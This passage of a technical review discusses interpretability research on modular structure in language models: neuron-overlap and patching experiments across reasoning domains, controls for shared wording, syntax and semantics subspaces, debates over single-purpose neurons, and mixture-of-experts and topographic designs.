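To test causal effects, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced each neuron's activity with the value it would have had in the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

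| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning strongly influences the average of 25.9 points because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Language is the clearest case. Its neurons hardly affected the other domains, and the other domains' neurons hardly affected language, a pattern called a double dissociation.

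Replacing neurons' activity disrupts a model more than silencing them, because the new values push the model toward the wrong answer. In He and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a transplant than to a lesion. Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons set to zero. Averaged equally over the four domains, the drop was 5.0 points within a domain and 0.7 points across domains, compared with 18.3 and 2.0 for replacement. The effect is still selective, but the model can evidently solve most problems without these neurons. They carry information about the answer that the model uses, but other neurons seem able to supply much of it.

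The separation also depends on how many neurons count as part of a module:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, within / across domains | Accuracy drop in Qwen2.5-32B, within / across domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% / 2.4% | 15.0 / 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% / 3.0% | 18.3 / 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 29.0 / 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% / 10.2% | 43.0 / 16.6 points |

At 5%, the overlap in neurons is nearly as large between domains as within them. The models therefore have specialised cores surrounded by a broad population of neurons that serve several domains, and where to draw the boundary between the two is a choice.

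Han and colleagues suggest that the specialisation keeps computations from interfering with one another, both while the model runs and while it learns. They note that the training loss doesn't penalise the number of active neurons, so modules can form without pressure to save energy, a common explanation for modules in the brain. Their experiments don't test the interference explanation directly. They also don't measure the weight paths between the neurons of a domain, so the modules they found are functional, and it is unknown whether the neurons in each module are coupled.

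### Could shared wording explain the groups?

In the pool of autapses, functional clusters came from the input weights alone. A similar problem could arise in language models, because tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. A model could use similar neurons for problems in the same domain because their wording is similar, even if they require different reasoning.

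In the first of two kinds of control, Han and colleagues applied the same method to GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters that can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Its within-domain overlap exceeded its cross-domain overlap by 0.37 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), compared with at least 0.68 in each large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2 small's figure fell to 0.17. Shared wording therefore doesn't automatically produce the four domains.

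However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem. If its activity barely differed between them, attribution patching could detect little. A large model could also respond to subtle similarities in wording that don't affect GPT-2. The GPT-2 control therefore makes it less likely that similar wording explains the result, but can't rule it out.

The other control measured the similarity of the prompts directly and clustered the tasks by that instead. None of the four measures recovered the domains nearly as well as neuron overlap did:

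| Basis for clustering | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts, weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues also used a regression to test whether belonging to the same domain predicts neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Much of the domain effect therefore overlaps with similarity in meaning. This overlap is hard to interpret because a good measure of meaning will partly capture the domain.

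No control varied the format of the prompt or answer independently of the domain. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, which could increase the overlap between the neurons they use. Many formal tasks end in a number, and attribution at the last token may pick out neurons that help produce numbers. The best evidence against this explanation is that arithmetic problems in digits and in words used the same neurons, although their questions and answers looked different. A fuller test would cross domain with format, for example by including physical problems with numerical answers, as well as sums embedded in stories about people's feelings.

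### Syntax and semantics as subspaces

Saha and colleagues looked for a separation within the language domain, between a sentence's grammar and its meaning. They trained a linear map to divide a model's activity into a syntactic and a semantic subspace. They paired each of 3,900 sentences with a paraphrase and with a generated sentence that had the same grammatical template but different words. The map learned to place each sentence close to its paraphrase in the semantic subspace and close to the generated sentence in the syntactic subspace.

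They then tested the map on 627 new sentences by retrieval. In the syntactic test, the model has to find a sentence's one grammatical twin among 70 paraphrases. The score is

$$S_1 = \frac{\text{Syn} - \text{Sem}}{\text{Syn}}$$

where Syn and Sem are the success rates of the two subspaces. A second score, $S_2$, does the same for finding one paraphrase among 70 grammatical twins.

| Allowed map | $S_1$ (syntax) | $S_2$ (semantics) |
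|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any well-behaved linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The paper attributes these results to Pythia 410M in one place and to GPT-2 XL in another. A score of 0.94 means that the semantic subspace found the grammatical twin one-sixteenth as often as the syntactic subspace did. The score doesn't show how often either subspace succeeded, because 80% against 5% and 16% against 1% both give 0.94.

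This is weaker evidence than a lesion would give, because retrieval shows only that the two kinds of information can be separated, not that the model uses the two subspaces for different jobs. The paper's abstract describes the language result as a dissociation under ablation, but Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in their recurrent networks. They name behavioural tests of this kind as a next step.

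Surface features could again explain the result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words. They argue that grammatical twins don't, because few tokens match at the same position. But counting by position can miss shared words if an earlier word takes up more tokens in one sentence and shifts the rest along. In one of their examples, a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes is the twin of one about birds communicating through songs, and both contain "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues average the activity over all tokens in a sentence, so a subspace that mostly recorded such function words might do well on the syntactic test.

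The poor result for single units is also compatible with Han and colleagues' findings. Saha and colleagues analysed the residual stream at the output of a late layer, whereas Han and colleagues analysed MLP neurons. Rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. MLP neurons do have a special status, because the activation function applies to each one separately.

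### Does each neuron have one job?

A single MLP neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so many researchers have assumed that these neurons are hard to interpret. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these learned features, and they trace circuits through neurons directly. This supports Han and colleagues' decision to look for modules among neurons.

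On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles. Cammarata estimated that about 7% of poles have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

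A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects pointed, V-shaped contours, which both have. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about four points, so the result depends much more on how "one main job" is defined. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix meanings. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they aren't comparable. Counting poles also raises the figure, since a neuron that has one job when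 positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that units in recurrent networks specialise when their activity can't be negative. Counting each pole of a neuron as a separate unit fits this argument, because it splits the neuron into two units whose activity is never negative.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that responds to a single feature is not a module for a single task. A detector of pointed shapes helps in recognising cats, cars and flames, so it would belong to several tasks. Conversely, a group of neurons could serve only arithmetic even if each one responds to a confusing mixture of numbers. Single-feature neurons would make modules easier to find and describe, and one whose feature is useful across tasks could plausibly be reused. But the estimates are about what activates a neuron, not which tasks would fail without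 it.

### Experts with fixed boundaries

In the models that Han and colleagues studied, training determined which neurons belonged together. Mixture-of-experts models reverse this. Their designers replace an MLP with several separate ones, called experts, before training begins. A small router then chooses a few experts for each token:

$$\mathbf{x} \to \mathbf{x} + \sum_{e \in \text{top } k} g_e(\mathbf{x})\,E_e(\mathbf{x})$$

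Here $E_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is the weight that the router gives it. With eight experts of equal size and $k = 2$, each token uses a quarter of the expert parameters. Han and colleagues note that efficiency has been the main reason for adopting this design. The boundaries between experts are known from the start, but they don't determine what each expert does. Béna and Goodman showed this on a small scale with fixed modules.

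The router's only input is the token's current activity, which reflects both the token itself and the task. For example, let $w$ be +1 if the token is a digit and −1 if it is a word, and let $m$ be +1 if the subtask is arithmetic and −1 if it isn't. The router sends the token to expert A if the score is positive and to expert B otherwise.

| Input | Router 1: $3w + m$ | Router 2: $w + 3m$ |
|---|---|---|
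| Sum in digits | 4, expert A | 4, expert A |
| Sum in words | −2, expert B | 2, expert A |
| Date in digits | 2, expert A | −2, expert B |
| Story in words | −4, expert B | −4, expert B |

Router 1 has made A an expert in digits, and router 2 has made it an expert in arithmetic. If the training data contain only the first and last kinds of input, the two routers are indistinguishable. The difference appears when the correlation between format and subtask changes, which Liu and colleagues expected to break up functional modules. Both experts survive the change here, but router 1 sends sums written in words to an expert that was never trained on arithmetic. Under the three requirements for reuse, the old solution persists and may be sufficient, but router 1 doesn't give the new task access to it.

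Routing also partly protects experts from forgetting, as in the separate modules of Korte and colleagues, because a token produces no gradient for experts the router doesn't select.

Designers can push experts toward subtasks rather than leave the division to the router. Han and colleagues cite 2026 work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who gave experts a specialisation modelled on the brain. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. Because the researchers induced the specialisation, the result doesn't show what experts learn when the only goals are accuracy and efficiency. Han and colleagues' paired arithmetic tasks would be a good way to test this. If experts specialise by subtask, the router should send sums in digits and sums in words to the same experts.

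### Language models with a map

In a topographic model, each unit has a position, and training usually encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. In a second study from 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a topographic model that handles more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Han and colleagues report that it contained groups of neurons that responded to different forms of reasoning. The study didn't test how far these groups overlapped or whether the model's behaviour depended on them.

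Patches on such a map are informative only if the layout changes what the model learns, because anyone could sort an ordinary transformer's neurons into patches after training without changing its behaviour. Even if the layout does change what the model learns, a reward for similar responses acts on the neurons' activity, not on the coupling between them.

The distance penalty of Liu, Gan and Tegmark acts on connections, but neurons within a transformer layer have none between them. The penalty would have to apply between layers, as it did in their feedforward networks. Transformer neurons in different layers don't connect directly either. Each one reads from and writes to the shared residual stream, whose coordinates have no positions, so a single weight has no length. A designer would have to penalise the weight paths $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ by the distance between the two neurons,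 or assign positions to the stream's coordinates as well.
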